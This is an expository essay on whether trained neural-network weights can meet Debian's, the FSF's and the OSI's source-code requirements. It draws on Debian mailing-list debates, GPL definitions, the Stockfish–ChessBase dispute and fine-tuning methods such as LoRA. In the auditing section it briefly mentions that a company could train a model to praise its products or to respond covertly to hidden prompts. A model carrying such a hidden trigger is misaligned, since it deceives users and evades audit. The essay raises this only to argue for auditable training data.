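# Whether Trained Model Weights Can Meet Free Software Distribution Guidelines

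## What the guidelines require and what a trained model contains

A Linux distribution is an operating system that a project puts together from thousands of separately written programs, which it compiles and publishes as packages. Some distributions accept only free software, which anyone may use, study, change and pass on, and use written guidelines to decide what qualifies. Debian, a volunteer project, has the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG). The Free Software Foundation, which sponsors the GNU operating system, has the Free System Distribution Guidelines (FSDG), which it uses to decide which distributions to endorse. The Open Source Initiative, a body that approves software licences, has the Open Source Definition. All three documents require source code as well as a suitable licence, because someone with only the compiled program can run it but will struggle to change it.

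These rules are awkward to apply to trained neural networks. A training program computes a network's behaviour from data, without anyone writing it line by line, and outputs a file of numbers called weights or parameters. Even people who share a definition of source code for ordinary programs disagree about whether a network's source is the weights, the training data, or both.

The disagreement has practical consequences when Debian reviews a package. Suppose a developer uploads a small program that reads handwritten digits from scanned forms. The upload contains a few hundred lines of C and a 100-kilobyte file of weights, both under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the work. The C code is routine, but a reviewer must use the wording of the guidelines to decide whether the weights may enter the free archive.

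### The wording of the source clauses

Under point 2 of the DFSG, as printed in Debian's Policy Manual, every program has to come with its source, and people must be free to pass on both the source and the compiled version. This is the only point that requires anyone to supply something. The others concern licence terms, such as whether they permit resale and modified versions or exclude some people or uses.

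None of the ten points defines source code, a gap Debian developers noticed long before neural networks made it matter. In April 2004 Thomas Bushnell complained, in the mailing-list thread *Social Contract GR's Affect on sarge* ("sarge" was the code name of the next release), that the DFSG had no definition and that importing one from the GNU General Public License (GPL) was a mistake. Bushnell gave the example of a font, where being able to tweak the bitmap might be enough because a rendered font is only its bitmap. The reply was that the DFSG names the GPL among its example licences, which lends some weight to the GPL's definition even if other definitions remain possible.

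In practice, Debian borrows the GPL's description of source code when it applies DFSG point 2. Its package checkers use a ready-made bug report, *source-is-missing*, for files that seem to lack sources in "preferred forms of modification", a phrase that comes from the GPL. The report cites DFSG point 2 as the rule that the package breaks.

Section 1 of GPL version 3, which CERN's *O2 License Information* reproduces, defines the source code for a work as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it", and object code as any other form. People who distribute object code must provide the "Corresponding Source", which covers everything a recipient needs in source form to build, install, run and change the program, along with the scripts that control those steps. They may leave out general-purpose tools that they used unmodified, and anything that users can regenerate automatically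 from the rest. For a work in source form, the Corresponding Source is the work itself.

That last rule affects what a distributor of model weights must provide under the GPL. If the weights file is source code, the distributor only has to provide that file, but if it is object code, the distributor must also provide whatever generated it.

The Open Source Definition began as the DFSG with the references to Debian removed. In the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006), the second point repeats the Debian sentence and adds that the source has to be in the form a programmer would choose to work on when changing the program. It excludes deliberately obfuscated code and intermediate forms such as "the output of a preprocessor or translator". Readers who regard training as translation from data into numbers will think this excludes weights, while those who regard weights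 as what programmers actually edit will think they are the preferred form.

The Free Software Foundation's *Free System Distribution Guidelines (GNU FSDG)* apply to "information for practical use", all of which "must be available in source form", and define source as "the form of the information that is preferred for making changes to it". All three definitions therefore test for the form preferred for making changes, but one applies that test to a work, another to a program, and the FSDG to information.

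### Files that are not programs

A developer might try to avoid the problem by classifying the weights as data, because point 2 of the DFSG refers to "the program" and a table of numbers is not obviously a program.

The FSDG cover software, documentation, fonts "and other data that has direct functional applications", but not artistic works or statements of opinion. A game's fictional map or graphics can therefore ship under a licence that allows only verbatim copying, because the Free Software Foundation considers them decoration with no practical function. Weights that turn a scan into a digit do have a practical function, so they fall within the guidelines. The guidelines also discuss device drivers, where manufacturers sometimes embed nonfree firmware as a large array of numbers. A free distribution must remove that firmware, but other arrays in a driver may be harmless, so the guidelines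 advise finding out what the data is for before deciding. By that reasoning, the numeric format of a weights file does not determine whether a free distribution can include it.

If someone decides that weights need building, the FSDG's self-hosting rule also matters. Users of a free distribution must be able to develop and build the system with the tools that come with it. The distribution cannot include free software that only a nonfree tool can build.

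Debian adopted a similarly broad scope by vote. The DFSG are part of its Social Contract, a promise to users. The 1997 version of the contract used "software" in places where the present text uses "works". Developers made the change in April 2004 by adopting what Debian's *General Resolution* (2004) lists as "Editorial amendments to the social contract". Since then, Debian has promised that "the Debian system and all its components will be free" according to the guidelines. Those components include documentation, fonts, images and tables of numbers.

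The vote did not change the DFSG, so point 2 still uses the word "program". The data argument gets a little support from this, because the promise covers everything while point 2 mentions only programs. Reviewers' working rules give it less support. A February 2017 patch to the *REJECT-FAQ*, the list of common reasons for rejecting a package, adds an entry under which "source must be present for all files in the source package itself", including copies of other projects' code that a developer has bundled for convenience.

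### Where a package can go and who decides

Debian divides its archive into areas, and a reviewer's decision about the weights determines which area can hold the digit reader. The rules below come from version 4.7.4.1 of the Policy Manual, which Debian (2026) last revised on 31 March.

Packages in main must meet the DFSG and must not need anything outside main to compile or run. Only main counts as the Debian distribution. The contrib area holds packages that meet the DFSG but depend on something outside main. The non-free area holds packages that fail the DFSG or are encumbered by patents or other legal problems. For works whose source is unavailable, the manual leaves the remaining policy requirements to be decided case by case. A work that nobody has permission to redistribute cannot go on Debian's servers.

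If the digit reader's weights pass the DFSG, everything goes into main. If they fail but the licence allows redistribution, the developer can put the weights in non-free and the C program in contrib, because the program is free but useless without them. A version that fetched its weights from a website after installation would also belong in contrib. If the reviewer insists that Debian build the weights itself, the training data and training program must be in main too, since main packages cannot take their build materials from anywhere else.

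A model that fails the test may still be hosted on Debian's servers, but it cannot be part of what Debian calls its system. Debian already has a separate area, non-free-firmware, for firmware that comes without source, as the code that hardware devices need to start up often does. The Social Contract that Debian (2022) ratified on 1 October of that year allows such firmware on the official installation media, though Debian did not declare it free. Debian has no comparable area for model weights.

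Every new Debian package waits in a queue called NEW until someone has checked it by hand. For years the FTP Masters, a small team that also ran the archive and its tools, did this work. Andreas Tille, then the Debian Project Leader, discussed the delays in *Package Acceptance in Debian* (2025), his slides for a session that July. He listed "manual review of every file" among the causes and noted that one person handled most of the queue. Other developers saw the team as a "black box".

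On 26 October 2025 Tille split the team into the Archive Operations Team and the DFSG, Licensing & New Packages Team (DFSG Team), which took over the queue. Apparently not everyone understood the split, even inside the team. In the 2026 thread *New delegation for DFSG, Licensing & New Packages Team*, Joerg Jaspert, a member of the old team, wrote that the FTP Master delegation stood unchanged alongside the new one. Another participant replied by quoting Tille's announcement, which revokes that delegation. The January 2026 appointment in the same thread names five members of the DFSG Team: Andrew McMillan, Emmanuel Arias, Nicolas Mora, Mechtilde Stehmann and Reinhard Tartler. According to LWN's *Debian DFSG Team announces new dashboard and queue processes*, Tartler said the immediate goal was to reduce the queue.

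Debian's *The DFSG, Licensing & New Packages Team* describes the team's main duty as confirming that new packages fully comply with the DFSG. Finding bugs is the maintainer's job. Debian's *DFSG NEW Queue* lists the team's procedural commitments, which bear directly on weights. Each rejection will cite the DFSG clause, licence conflict or policy violation at issue. Reviewers will not invent requirements during review, and they will take any grey area that needs a new policy to the wider project before enforcing anything. A developer who disagrees can reply to the rejection, then go to the debian-legal mailing list, and as a last resort complain to the Project Leader that the team has exceeded its authority.

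Developers already disagreed before the split about how much a reviewing team may decide alone. In *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024), a thread about a draft definition from the Open Source Initiative, one developer thought that ruling on AI models went beyond the FTP Masters' mission. Stefano Zacchiroli asked how it could, since the FTP Masters already decide on new packages largely on licensing grounds. Debian's documents give each of them some support. The Policy Manual refers readers to the REJECT-FAQ for the project's "current working interpretation of the DFSG", which suggests considerable authority, but the REJECT-FAQ's own page describes the list as "purely informational".

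Questions too large for the team can go to a General Resolution (GR), a binding vote of all Debian developers. One developer proposes a text and others second it. A discussion period follows, in which developers can put rival options on the ballot, and then the vote opens. The 2004 amendment is a convenient example of the arithmetic. Andrew Suffield proposed it and five developers seconded it; discussion ran from 28 March to 11 April and voting for two weeks after that. Debian had 911 developers. The quorum is three times half the square root of that number:

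3 × (√911 ÷ 2) ≈ 45.3

At least that many voters had to prefer the amendment to the alternative. Debian recorded that 174 did and 39 preferred the alternative. Because the proposal changed the Social Contract, a foundation document, it also needed a three-to-one majority, and it got about 4.5 to one. An ordinary resolution needs only a simple majority.

Debian has not yet voted on a general resolution about model weights. Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, proposed one in April 2025 and eight people seconded it, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), but Zhou then withdrew it. Debian's August 2026 vote on AI concerned people who use language models to help write their contributions. The winning option encourages them to disclose that use, according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*. It has no bearing on whether a weights file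 can enter main.

### From training data to a weights file

The digit reader is small enough to follow from start to finish. Its author starts with scanned digits. A script crops and centres them, discards the illegible ones and saves each of the remaining 60,000 as a 28 by 28 grid of grey values, or 784 numbers. People have typed in a label for each image, giving the digit it shows.

The author then writes a training program. It fixes the shape of the network, here 784 inputs, 32 intermediate units and 10 outputs, one per digit. Two formulas describe what the network computes from an image x:

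h = max(0, Ax + a)

y = Bh + b

A is a table of 32 by 784 numbers, and B is a table of 10 by 32. a and b are lists of 32 and 10 numbers. The ten values in y are scores, and the highest one determines the network's answer. The 25,450 numbers in A, a, B and b are the weights, and at four bytes each they take up about 100 kilobytes. The images take up 47 megabytes, more than 400 times as much.

At the start the training program fills the tables with random numbers, so the scores are worthless. It then takes a batch of, say, 100 images, computes their scores and measures with a single number L, the loss, how badly the scores fit the labels. For each weight w it works out how L would change if w moved slightly, and shifts w a little in the direction that lowers L:

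w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η, perhaps 0.01, controls the size of the step. One pass through the images takes 600 updates, and twenty passes take 12,000. After each pass the program saves the current numbers as a checkpoint, in case the machine crashes or an earlier version works better. The author publishes the last checkpoint as the weights file in the package.

The C code in the package is the inference program. It loads the tables, applies the two formulas to a new scan and prints the digit with the highest score. It runs without the images or the training program. The weights file does not record the labels, the learning rate or the scans that the cleaning script removed.

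Larger models use different formulas, but the file is the same sort of object. Zhou (2025), in *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, described it as "essentially a collection of matrices and vectors" that an inference program loads. Zhou also noted that some models learn from a simulator instead of collected data, and that the term AI covers image and audio models as well as the language models that most people now think of.

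A reviewer who wanted everything behind the digit reader could ask for a fairly long list:

- the raw scans, including the rejected ones
- the cleaning script, which embodies decisions about what counts as legible
- the labels, without which somebody would have to go through all the images again
- the training program, with the shape of the network in it
- the settings, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes
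- the random seeds, which fix the starting numbers and the order of the images
- the intermediate checkpoints
- the final weights
- the inference program

Upstream authors (the people who wrote the software that a distribution packages) often publish only the last two. They can argue that this is enough, because a user can fine-tune the finished weights, meaning continue training them on new images, without the original scans. The dispute is over which item on the list is the "preferred form".

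A model is usually called "open-weight" if anyone can download its weights. It may come with all of its data and code or with none of it, and its licence may be free or may forbid commercial use. Zhou's proposal mentions "Open Weights" in a narrower sense, for models under a free licence whose training data or training program is missing.

### Permission to change and the means to change

Any review of a model raises two separate questions. The first is whether the licence lets the user copy the file, change it and pass it on. The second is whether the user has received the source, meaning what is needed to change the file. The answers tend to match for ordinary programs, since most free software authors publish their source anyway, but they often differ for weights.

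The digit reader's MIT licence meets the guidelines' licensing requirements, but it doesn't oblige an author to supply source, so whether the model meets the source requirement remains open. Debian's template bug report *source-is-missing*, which applies to all packages, states that the DFSG require source even though some licences allow people to leave it out. The template gives such a bug the severity "serious".

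Licence problems with models are usually easy to rule on. Weights that the author offers for research only, or for any use except in a business, fail point 6 of the DFSG, which forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour, and publishing the data would not change that. Zhou thought these cases needed no vote. Zhou also saw no need for a vote where the weights, data, training program and inference program are all released under free licences. That left models under a licence like MIT or Apache-2.0 whose data is private, proprietary or otherwise unavailable to the public, or whose author has withheld the training program. Either gap is enough, so this group would include a digit reader with public scans but no published training program.

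The GPL can also make the source question a legal one. Under the MIT licence, Debian could lawfully ship the digit reader's weights from non-free even if its reviewers decided that the scans were the true source. Had the author put the weights under the GPL and kept the scans private, the same decision would mean that Debian was distributing object code without its Corresponding Source. That would breach the licence in any area of the archive, including non-free, even though the GPL is a free licence.

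## Whether weights are source code or compiled output

Whether Debian could lawfully ship GPL-licensed weights without the scans used to train them depends on which of the two is the source. Debian developers argued about this at length in April and May 2025, mostly in mailing-list replies to Zhou's proposal. The replies tend to conflate what a weights file is, how training resembles compiling, and how people usually modify models.

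### Software or content

The source requirement might not apply to weights if they are content like a landscape photograph, for which nobody expects source code. Aigars Mahinovs (2025) argued in the thread that a model is not software and that its training data is not source code. Mahinovs compared a model to the map file that a navigation program loads to compute a route. Much of OpenStreetMap, a world map made by volunteers, came from government databases and small corrections by local people. No one expects a developer to collect all of that data again, and the developer can still modify the finished map, for example by adding an island or deleting a country.

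The usual reply is that weights perform a task. In the comment thread *Back to basics*, LWN editor jzb (2025) argued this way, saying that people use a model to get something done, whereas a PDF or an audio file is merely content. Speech Note, a program that transcribes recordings, produces very different text depending on which model the user loads, and someone could train a model to leave out certain words. jzb thought that some fonts might fall between content and models, and another commenter linked to a font that is also an AI model.

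The reply is correct, but it doesn't distinguish weights from a map, because a navigation program's route depends on its map too. A better distinction is that people can read a map file. They can check each road's coordinates against the real road and correct them individually. None of the 25,450 numbers in the digit reader corresponds to anything a person could check that way.

Calling weights data would not be enough to get them into Debian's main archive. Debian's promise covers every component of the system, and since December 2008 its reject list has included PDF documentation among the files that need source. Debian has been more lenient about some other works. *Proposal*, a draft resolution by Langasek (2006), asked developers to endorse the release team's practice of requiring a free licence, but not source, for images, video and fonts. It noted that the preferred form of a video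 can be orders of magnitude larger than the finished file, and that converting it may take non-free tools. The point about size also applies to many models. The draft also classified device firmware as data, and Sven Luther (2006) replied the next morning under the subject line *calling firmware code data is not being honest with ourselves*.

The votes that autumn settled little. Don Armstrong proposed requiring source for all "programmatic works" and only recommending it for the rest. In Debian's tally, this lost to further discussion by 149 votes to 136. An option on a separate ballot kept Langasek's sentence on images, video and fonts and added an exception for firmware. It beat further discussion by 199 to 111 but needed a three-to-one majority. A reviewer who wanted to treat weights as data could therefore cite a lenient practice for a few kinds of file, but not an adopted rule.

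### The compiler analogy

In the rationale Debian published with the proposal, Zhou compared training a model to compiling the text editor Emacs with gcc, the GNU compiler.

| Role | Emacs | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | emacs.c | training data |
| Processing software | gcc | training program |
| Output | executable | weights |

The mapping describes fairly well how the digit reader's author works. If the program misreads sevens with a crossbar, the author adds scans of them to the training data and runs the training program again, much as an Emacs developer edits emacs.c and recompiles. Someone who receives only the weights or the compiled binary has less to work with than the author does.

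Zhou's analogy is inconsistent about the training program. It compares the program to gcc and calls only the data source code, but then includes both the data and the program in the preferred form, even though gcc is not part of Emacs's source. The GPL's exemption for general-purpose tools suggests a closer match, in which gcc corresponds to the machine-learning library that many unrelated projects use. The training program corresponds to emacs.c because it determines the shape and settings of this particular network.

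The analogy is weaker in what a reader can learn from the input. emacs.c describes what the editor does in a language people can read, and gcc translates it into instructions with the same effect. Nobody can read 60,000 scans and work out how the network will separate a smudged 4 from a 9. A participant in *Training data access*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, argued on these grounds that a trained model is not even analogous to binary code. The data is a separate asset that helps somewhat in understanding the model, but it does not fully describe the model, and a user cannot change the model directly by editing the data.

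Training is also lossy and random. mirabilos (2025), in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, a comment thread at LWN, called a model a lossy compression of its input. But compilers also discard information, such as comments and variable names, which is one reason people want source code, so the loss if anything supports Zhou. Randomness is a bigger problem for the analogy. Two correct compilers should turn emacs.c into editors that behave alike, but the training data and program only partly determine a model's weights. If the digit reader's author changes the random seed, the program will produce 25,450 different numbers, and the new network may read some smudged scans differently.

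Matthias Urlichs (2025), one of the developers who seconded Zhou's proposal, described the stages of building a large language model. Model developers design an architecture, train a base model on a large corpus, adjust it with further training and human feedback, and then distil it by training a smaller model to imitate it. The weights from one stage are an input to the next, so whether a given file is output or raw material depends on who is using it.

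The most important difference between weights and compiled programs is that people routinely edit weights. In the LWN comments, kleptog (2025) wrote that a binary program is good only for execution, while the weights contain everything there is about the model and can serve as input for creating new ones. Urlichs answered a similar argument from Mahinovs by describing an Urlichs project that patches the compiled loader of libc, the basic C library on which most Linux programs depend, so that it searches a different directory. Debian still requires source for binaries, even though people can modify some of them without it. That is a fair reply to the claim that editability alone makes a file source code, but changing a directory name is a much smaller change than turning a general language model into a specialist in one company's documents.

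Mahinovs also objected to the analogy on legal grounds, arguing that in copyright law the model is a derivative work of the training program's source code but not of the training data. Wouter Verhelst (2025) disagreed, because models can often reproduce copyrighted works largely verbatim. Verhelst added that Debian already counts SVG drawings, LibreOffice documents and files from the image editor GIMP as source code, so counting training data would not be a big change. The copyright point probably matters little here, because the GPL defines source by how people modify a work, which doesn't depend on whether the work infringes copyright.

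### The case for weights as source

Mahinovs's main argument was that developers adapt a language model to a particular field by fine-tuning the finished weights on specialised data, so the "binary" is the form they prefer to modify. In Mahinovs's view, they need the original data only to recreate the model or develop a new one.

Mahinovs thought that a language model was like a very complicated configuration file, and a message quoting Mahinovs with approval (2025) includes an example. Suppose a programming editor saves its configuration as a binary memory dump, and an experienced maintainer uses the menus to create a good default setup. The editor can read and write the dump, which wasn't generated from any other file. The maintainer's experience shaped every choice, but nobody can package that experience as source code.

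Russ Allbery (2025) agreed that the dump has no separate source, but said this is because a human made it directly in the editor, whereas an automated process made the weights. Simon Richter (2025) objected to a related comparison, between training and the way experience becomes expert opinion, on the grounds that language models build no representation of knowledge separate from natural language. That claim about the inner workings of networks is contestable, and Allbery's answer doesn't depend on it. A simpler difference is that the digit reader's author can copy the scans onto a server, but the maintainer cannot copy years of experience.

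Mahinovs (2025) also questioned whether anyone would prefer to work from the training data. Soren Stoutner had called the data one of the preferred forms, and Mahinovs replied with a hypothetical model whose retraining takes 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors a month and costs billions of dollars. It is hard to see how anyone could "prefer" a form that almost nobody can afford to use. Mahinovs doubted that people would edit gigabytes of raw text by hand when they could change the script that selects and downloads it, which would make the script the preferred form. Mahinovs still wanted upstream to supply the training program, document the training, and give outsiders some reliable way to get the same data, rather than publish the weights alone.

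Sam Hartman, another Debian developer, drafted a rival resolution on similar grounds. Hartman (2025) wrote in *Proposal Alternative* that for language models the model itself is often the preferred form, given the cost of training. Hartman compared fine-tuning all the weights to changing a Smalltalk system, in which programmers modify a running environment and save all of it to a file. Hartman likened LoRA, a method that needs less computing power because it trains only a small add-on to the existing weights, to the patch files that point 4 of the DFSG allows.

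Allbery had instead compared fine-tuning to using a library without modifying it, which is by far the most common thing to do with a library. Few people ever want to change libc, but Debian wouldn't ship it without source, because sometimes someone does. Hartman rejected the comparison and seems to be right about full fine-tuning, which rewrites the numbers in the file. But Allbery's conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison. In a later message, Allbery accepted that weights are clearly enough for some modifications but denied that they are enough for all. Zhou's rationale gives examples of modifications that need more than the weights, such as changing how a language model splits text into units so that it can handle a new language.

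Zacchiroli (2025) takes a middle position that is hard to fault. Most modifications of big models will start from the weights, whether one counts users or uses. But the most general way to modify a model still requires the full dataset and training pipeline, even if most people, and Debian itself, can't afford to run it. The remaining question is how much Debian should require.

Allbery was also suspicious of the argument because its conclusion is "appealingly convenient". Treating training data as source would be difficult for Debian, so developers have a motive to conclude that it isn't source. Allbery preferred to admit that Debian probably couldn't handle the data in general, and then ask what to do about that.

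### Source as something to audit

Allbery's other objection, which applies even if nobody wants to retrain the model, is that source should be auditable and should show people, or their tools, how the software came to be as it is. Someone who has the digit reader's scans and labels can discover that the author labelled ambiguous sevens as ones. With only the weights, they can test the program on new sevens but can't see the labelling decision. Allbery was particularly worried about tampering, since a company could train a model to praise its products or to respond in a hidden way to certain prompts. Finding this in the training data would be hard, but finding it without the data is a form of reverse engineering.

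This demand goes beyond the GPL's definition, and Allbery presented it as a personal view of what source means, but Debian had applied something like it before. In May 2008 its archive team rejected Etoys, an authoring environment built on the Squeak dialect of Smalltalk and supplied as a saved environment, or image. Freudenberg (2008) forwarded the decision to Squeak's developers in *Smalltalk images considered harmful*. The reviewer, Thomas Viehmann, accepted that the image was the preferred form of modification, but asked whether anyone could audit it easily enough and whether Debian could see what had changed between versions.

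One participant in *Smalltalk images considered harmful* replied that the division between source and binary packages came from compiled languages and did not fit Smalltalk well. The participant said that the image was the natural form in which to make changes and that its designers had meant people to inspect it. Redrejo (2008), the packager, reported in June that Debian had accepted Etoys into non-free while the discussion continued. Redrejo considered the program free and thought the main obstacle was that nobody could rebuild the image, or check changes to it, from plain text files. Debian's package page for a later version, 5.0.2408-1, also lists Etoys under non-free.

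The precedent is awkward for Hartman, who brought up Smalltalk to defend models. Etoys was also easier to inspect than a weights file, because the source code of any class seemed to be available, as Viehmann noted. But this was one reviewer's decision, and Viehmann invited a wider discussion and acknowledged that the difficulty might come from a misunderstanding of Squeak.

### Whose preference counts

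The phrase "preferred form" leaves open whose preference counts. Debian packagers faced this question in 2016 while discussing processed JavaScript. Jonas Smedegaard (2016) held that it means the format upstream prefers to edit, for instance so that people can send changes back. The reply was that the requirement exists to give recipients the freedom and ability to modify the software, whatever upstream's workflow is.

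Urlichs argued that the test can't depend on what ordinary users prefer, because then Debian wouldn't need to ship the source code of nvim, a text editor that most of its users never modify. The test must therefore depend on what developers prefer, and Urlichs concluded that ready-made models fail it. That follows only if developers go back to the training data to modify a model. They plausibly do for the digit reader, which anyone can retrain on a laptop. Urlichs made a similar distinction between large language models and small models such as those in GNU Backgammon and Tesseract, a program that reads printed text. But developers who adapt a large language model mostly start from its weights, so large language models would pass the same test.

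Zhou wanted the test to protect experts, the minority who can rework a model at a fundamental level. In an earlier thread, *A Different Take on AI*, Sam Johnston (2025) argued that if even some practitioners want to use the data, upstream developers must include it. Taken literally, this is very strict, because somebody will always want an earlier stage. For example, a few researchers would like the digit reader's rejected scans.

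Under Hartman's draft, weights with tools for incremental training could pass if upstream actually modifies the model that way, but nothing passes if "the upstream of the software under consideration" keeps a better form private. Much depends on who counts as upstream. Suppose a volunteer writes a mail program around a company's language model, fine-tunes the model and publishes the fine-tuning data. The volunteer has never seen the company's original data and keeps nothing private. Under Hartman's wording, the mail program would apparently qualify, although the company has a more useful form of the base model on its own servers. Hartman meant to permit this, at least where users can swap one base model for another, and wanted to reward projects that make their fine-tuning available.

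Zacchiroli (2025) suggested that models might be the first case in which one file has several source codes, which different users prefer for different jobs. Langasek had described something similar in 2006, when he noted that some fonts exist in two forms that suit users with different tools. Those fonts convert from either form to the other without loss, so it hardly matters which one a distributor supplies. But no one can convert the digit reader's weights back into 60,000 scans, so a recipient who gets only the weights lacks the scans, even if both are preferred forms.

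Debian's Perl package had a similar problem with Configure, a script that examines a computer before Perl is compiled on it. Perl's developers generate the script with specialised tools, but they declared it "(a) preferred form of modification". Debian therefore instructed maintainers in the package's *README.source* to patch the script directly. Hartman (2016) thought the Perl maintainer was wrong and wanted Debian to include the sources behind the script too. Debian has included them since version 5.26.1-1 and now recommends editing them and regenerating the script, although the earlier practice of patching it directly may have been legitimate.

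Debian may also have been more lenient with Perl because the distribution can't do without it. *Browserified JavaScript in Debian* (Edge, 2016) reports developer Adrian Bunk's complaint that less important packages didn't get the same treatment. Those packages contained JavaScript that upstream had minified, by shortening names and removing spaces, or had merged from several modules into one file. Packagers often couldn't regenerate the files because the popular build tool Grunt relied on a non-free component. Under Debian's reject list, such generated files don't count as the preferred form, even when they are hard to rebuild. The archive team said only that it wouldn't oppose an exception for one release.

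### When upstream has discarded the data

A test that depends on which files upstream has gives a strange result if upstream deletes the scans. Debian's JavaScript packagers discussed such a rule for photographs in the thread *JavaScript policy?*. Under that rule, Debian should ask upstream for a better form of a JPEG image if upstream has one, and treat the JPEG as the source if upstream has nothing more suitable for modification. The digit reader's weights would then change from compiled output to source code when the author deleted the scans.

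Developers can have honest reasons for deleting training data. Allbery expected some upstream authors to treat it like object files, the temporary by-products of compiling, because they would start over if they ever retrained the model. Matthew Vernon (2025) asked what the preferred form is in that case for GNU Backgammon's networks. It could be the program that generates or collects new data, if upstream would use that program. In a failed 2006 resolution, Armstrong acknowledged that the original form of a work may no longer exist, and asked for source "to the greatest extent possible".

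Allbery would still refuse to call the weights source. On this view, source must put users on an equal footing with upstream and also explain how the model came about, which an author may no longer be able to do. The photograph rule is more lenient toward old projects that lost their data innocently, but it also gives authors who would rather not publish their data a reason to delete it. Reviewers would have no obvious way to tell innocent loss from deliberate deletion.

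### What the GPL makes a distributor hand over

These disagreements have legal consequences when the weights are included in a GPL program. Suppose the digit reader's C code is under the GPL and the build compiles the weights into the executable. If the weights count as part of the program, the distributor must provide their source along with the C code and the build scripts, and on Zhou's account that source includes the scans, the labels and the training program. If the weights are separate data that the program reads, the C code's GPL license doesn't apply to them, though Debian's own source requirement still might.

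A dispute over a chess program bears on whether weights can count as data separate from the program. Stockfish is a free chess engine, licensed under GPL version 3, that uses a small neural network to evaluate positions. In 2021 the company ChessBase started selling Fat Fritz 2. Stockfish's maintainer, VandeVondele, wrote in *Statement on Fat Fritz 2* that the product was Stockfish with a few changed lines of code and new weights that ChessBase considered proprietary. VandeVondele objected that the GPL requires distributors to provide all the information needed to build the program, and that ChessBase had released the matching C++ code only after a complaint, and without the weights.

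Chess programmers disagreed about whether the GPL covered the network weights. In the TalkChess thread *Fat Fritz 2*, one participant argued that someone who fixes a bug should be able to rebuild the same engine without the bug, which requires the same network. A passage posted in another thread, *It's not that complicated. Who said FF2 was an ongoing GPLv3 violation?*, distinguishes a network that links with the main program like a library, which can fall under the GPL, from a separate program that supplies data to it. Lichess' *Stockfish vs ChessBase, Round 1* quotes ChessBase's Wüllenweber admitting that the first version had entangled the network with the engine and calling this "a clear violation".

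Two Stockfish developers sued ChessBase in Munich, and the parties settled in November 2022. Chessengeria's *Fat Fritz 2* reprints a clause requiring any network that ChessBase offers for Stockfish to carry the GPL or a compatible licence, whether the network is included in the build or loaded at runtime. Covering networks loaded at runtime goes further than the argument from linking, but the settlement doesn't bind other distributors. This clause concerns the licence on the weights. Another obliges ChessBase to offer source code where a licence requires it, but doesn't define the source of a network, so the settlement doesn't establish that anyone owes users the training data.

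If the weights are object code, the burden falls mainly on people who redistribute the program. An author who owns the whole work can't infringe its copyright, but a redistributor such as Debian could. The participant in *Training data access* saw this as an obstacle to software freedom because every redistributor would have to be ready to provide a possibly enormous dataset, and a link to someone else's copy might not be enough, since datasets disappear.

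Debian had already faced the problem of missing source with firmware in the Linux kernel, where files of unexplained numbers arrived under the GPL. The winning option in the December 2008 vote was titled "Assume blobs comply with GPL unless proven otherwise", and received 191 votes against 160 for further discussion. It allowed the next release to include such firmware as long as this was legal and upstream's licence met the DFSG. An option to drop the source requirement for firmware got 180 votes to 169, far below the three-to-one majority it needed. The assumption was somewhat plausible for firmware, since an engineer could have typed a short table of hardware settings directly as numbers. It would be harder to defend for weights, which are known to come from a training program.

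## What can be changed or inspected with the weights alone

Part of the dispute over source is factual. Mahinovs and Hartman said that people adapt large models from the finished weights, and Zhou and Allbery replied that some changes need more than the weights. Researchers have now tried most of the changes in question, often on models whose training data they did not have.

### Fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

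Suppose a Debian user finds that the digit reader mistakes crossed sevens for fours. The user scans and labels a few hundred crossed sevens and continues training with the author's update rule. This doesn't require the original 60,000 scans, because the loss depends only on the current weights and the images the user supplies. The user needs a training program, but it doesn't have to be the author's, because the inference program contains the network's two formulas and a general machine-learning library can compute the derivatives from them.

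A user who trains the network only on sevens may make it worse at reading other digits, because the loss does not penalise errors on them. The author would prevent this by mixing in some of the original training scans. A user without those scans has to find substitutes, which is easy for digits but harder for a language model whose developer has not described its training data.

Fine-tuning a large model in full also takes far more memory than running it, because the training program keeps running averages for every weight it adjusts. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, the cheaper method that Hartman compared to patch files. It leaves a table of weights W with d rows and k columns untouched and trains two narrow tables, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns. The adapted model uses

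W′ = W + BA

The rank, r, is usually small. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4096 as an example of a table's width and 8 as an example of a rank. A 4096 by 4096 table has 16,777,216 entries. B and A have 32,768 each, so the update has 65,536, or 0.39% as many as the table.

B initially contains only zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts A and B. Afterwards, a developer can add BA to W and publish an ordinary weights file, or publish A and B separately as a small add-on that users can remove.

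Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. When they adapted only some of the tables, at rank 4, the saved changes shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. On a set of language tests, RoBERTa, a much smaller model, averaged 87.2 with their method and 86.4 with full fine-tuning. They took the second figure from earlier work, so the difference may not mean much, but their method was not obviously worse.

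This supports Mahinovs on the most common kind of change. But low-rank adaptation does not change the network's shape or vocabulary, and most of Zhou's examples are changes to those.

### Tokenizers, context windows and architecture

In the rationale Debian published, Zhou listed four changes for which "merely AI model itself is not enough": a new tokenizer, a longer context window, a different position encoding and an improved architecture. This is literally true, because each change requires at least some text and further training. But Zhou's argument depends on the stronger claim that these changes require the original data or training program.

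A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are units from a fixed list. The weights include a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. A tokenizer designed mainly for English may cut a Ukrainian word into many fragments, which makes the model slow in Ukrainian. Replacing the tokenizer requires finding embeddings for tokens that the model has never processed.

Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025), in *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, did this for Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. They added more than 80,000 tokens to improve its Ukrainian coverage, kept the original model as a teacher, and trained only the new embeddings until the modified model's internal outputs resembled the teacher's. This took seven hours and about 240 million tokens of Ukrainian text from a separate collection. The model's average score fell from 78.18 to 77.27 on comprehension and knowledge tests,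 and from 12.68 to 11.81 on translation and summarising, but it ran almost 50% faster on Ukrainian.

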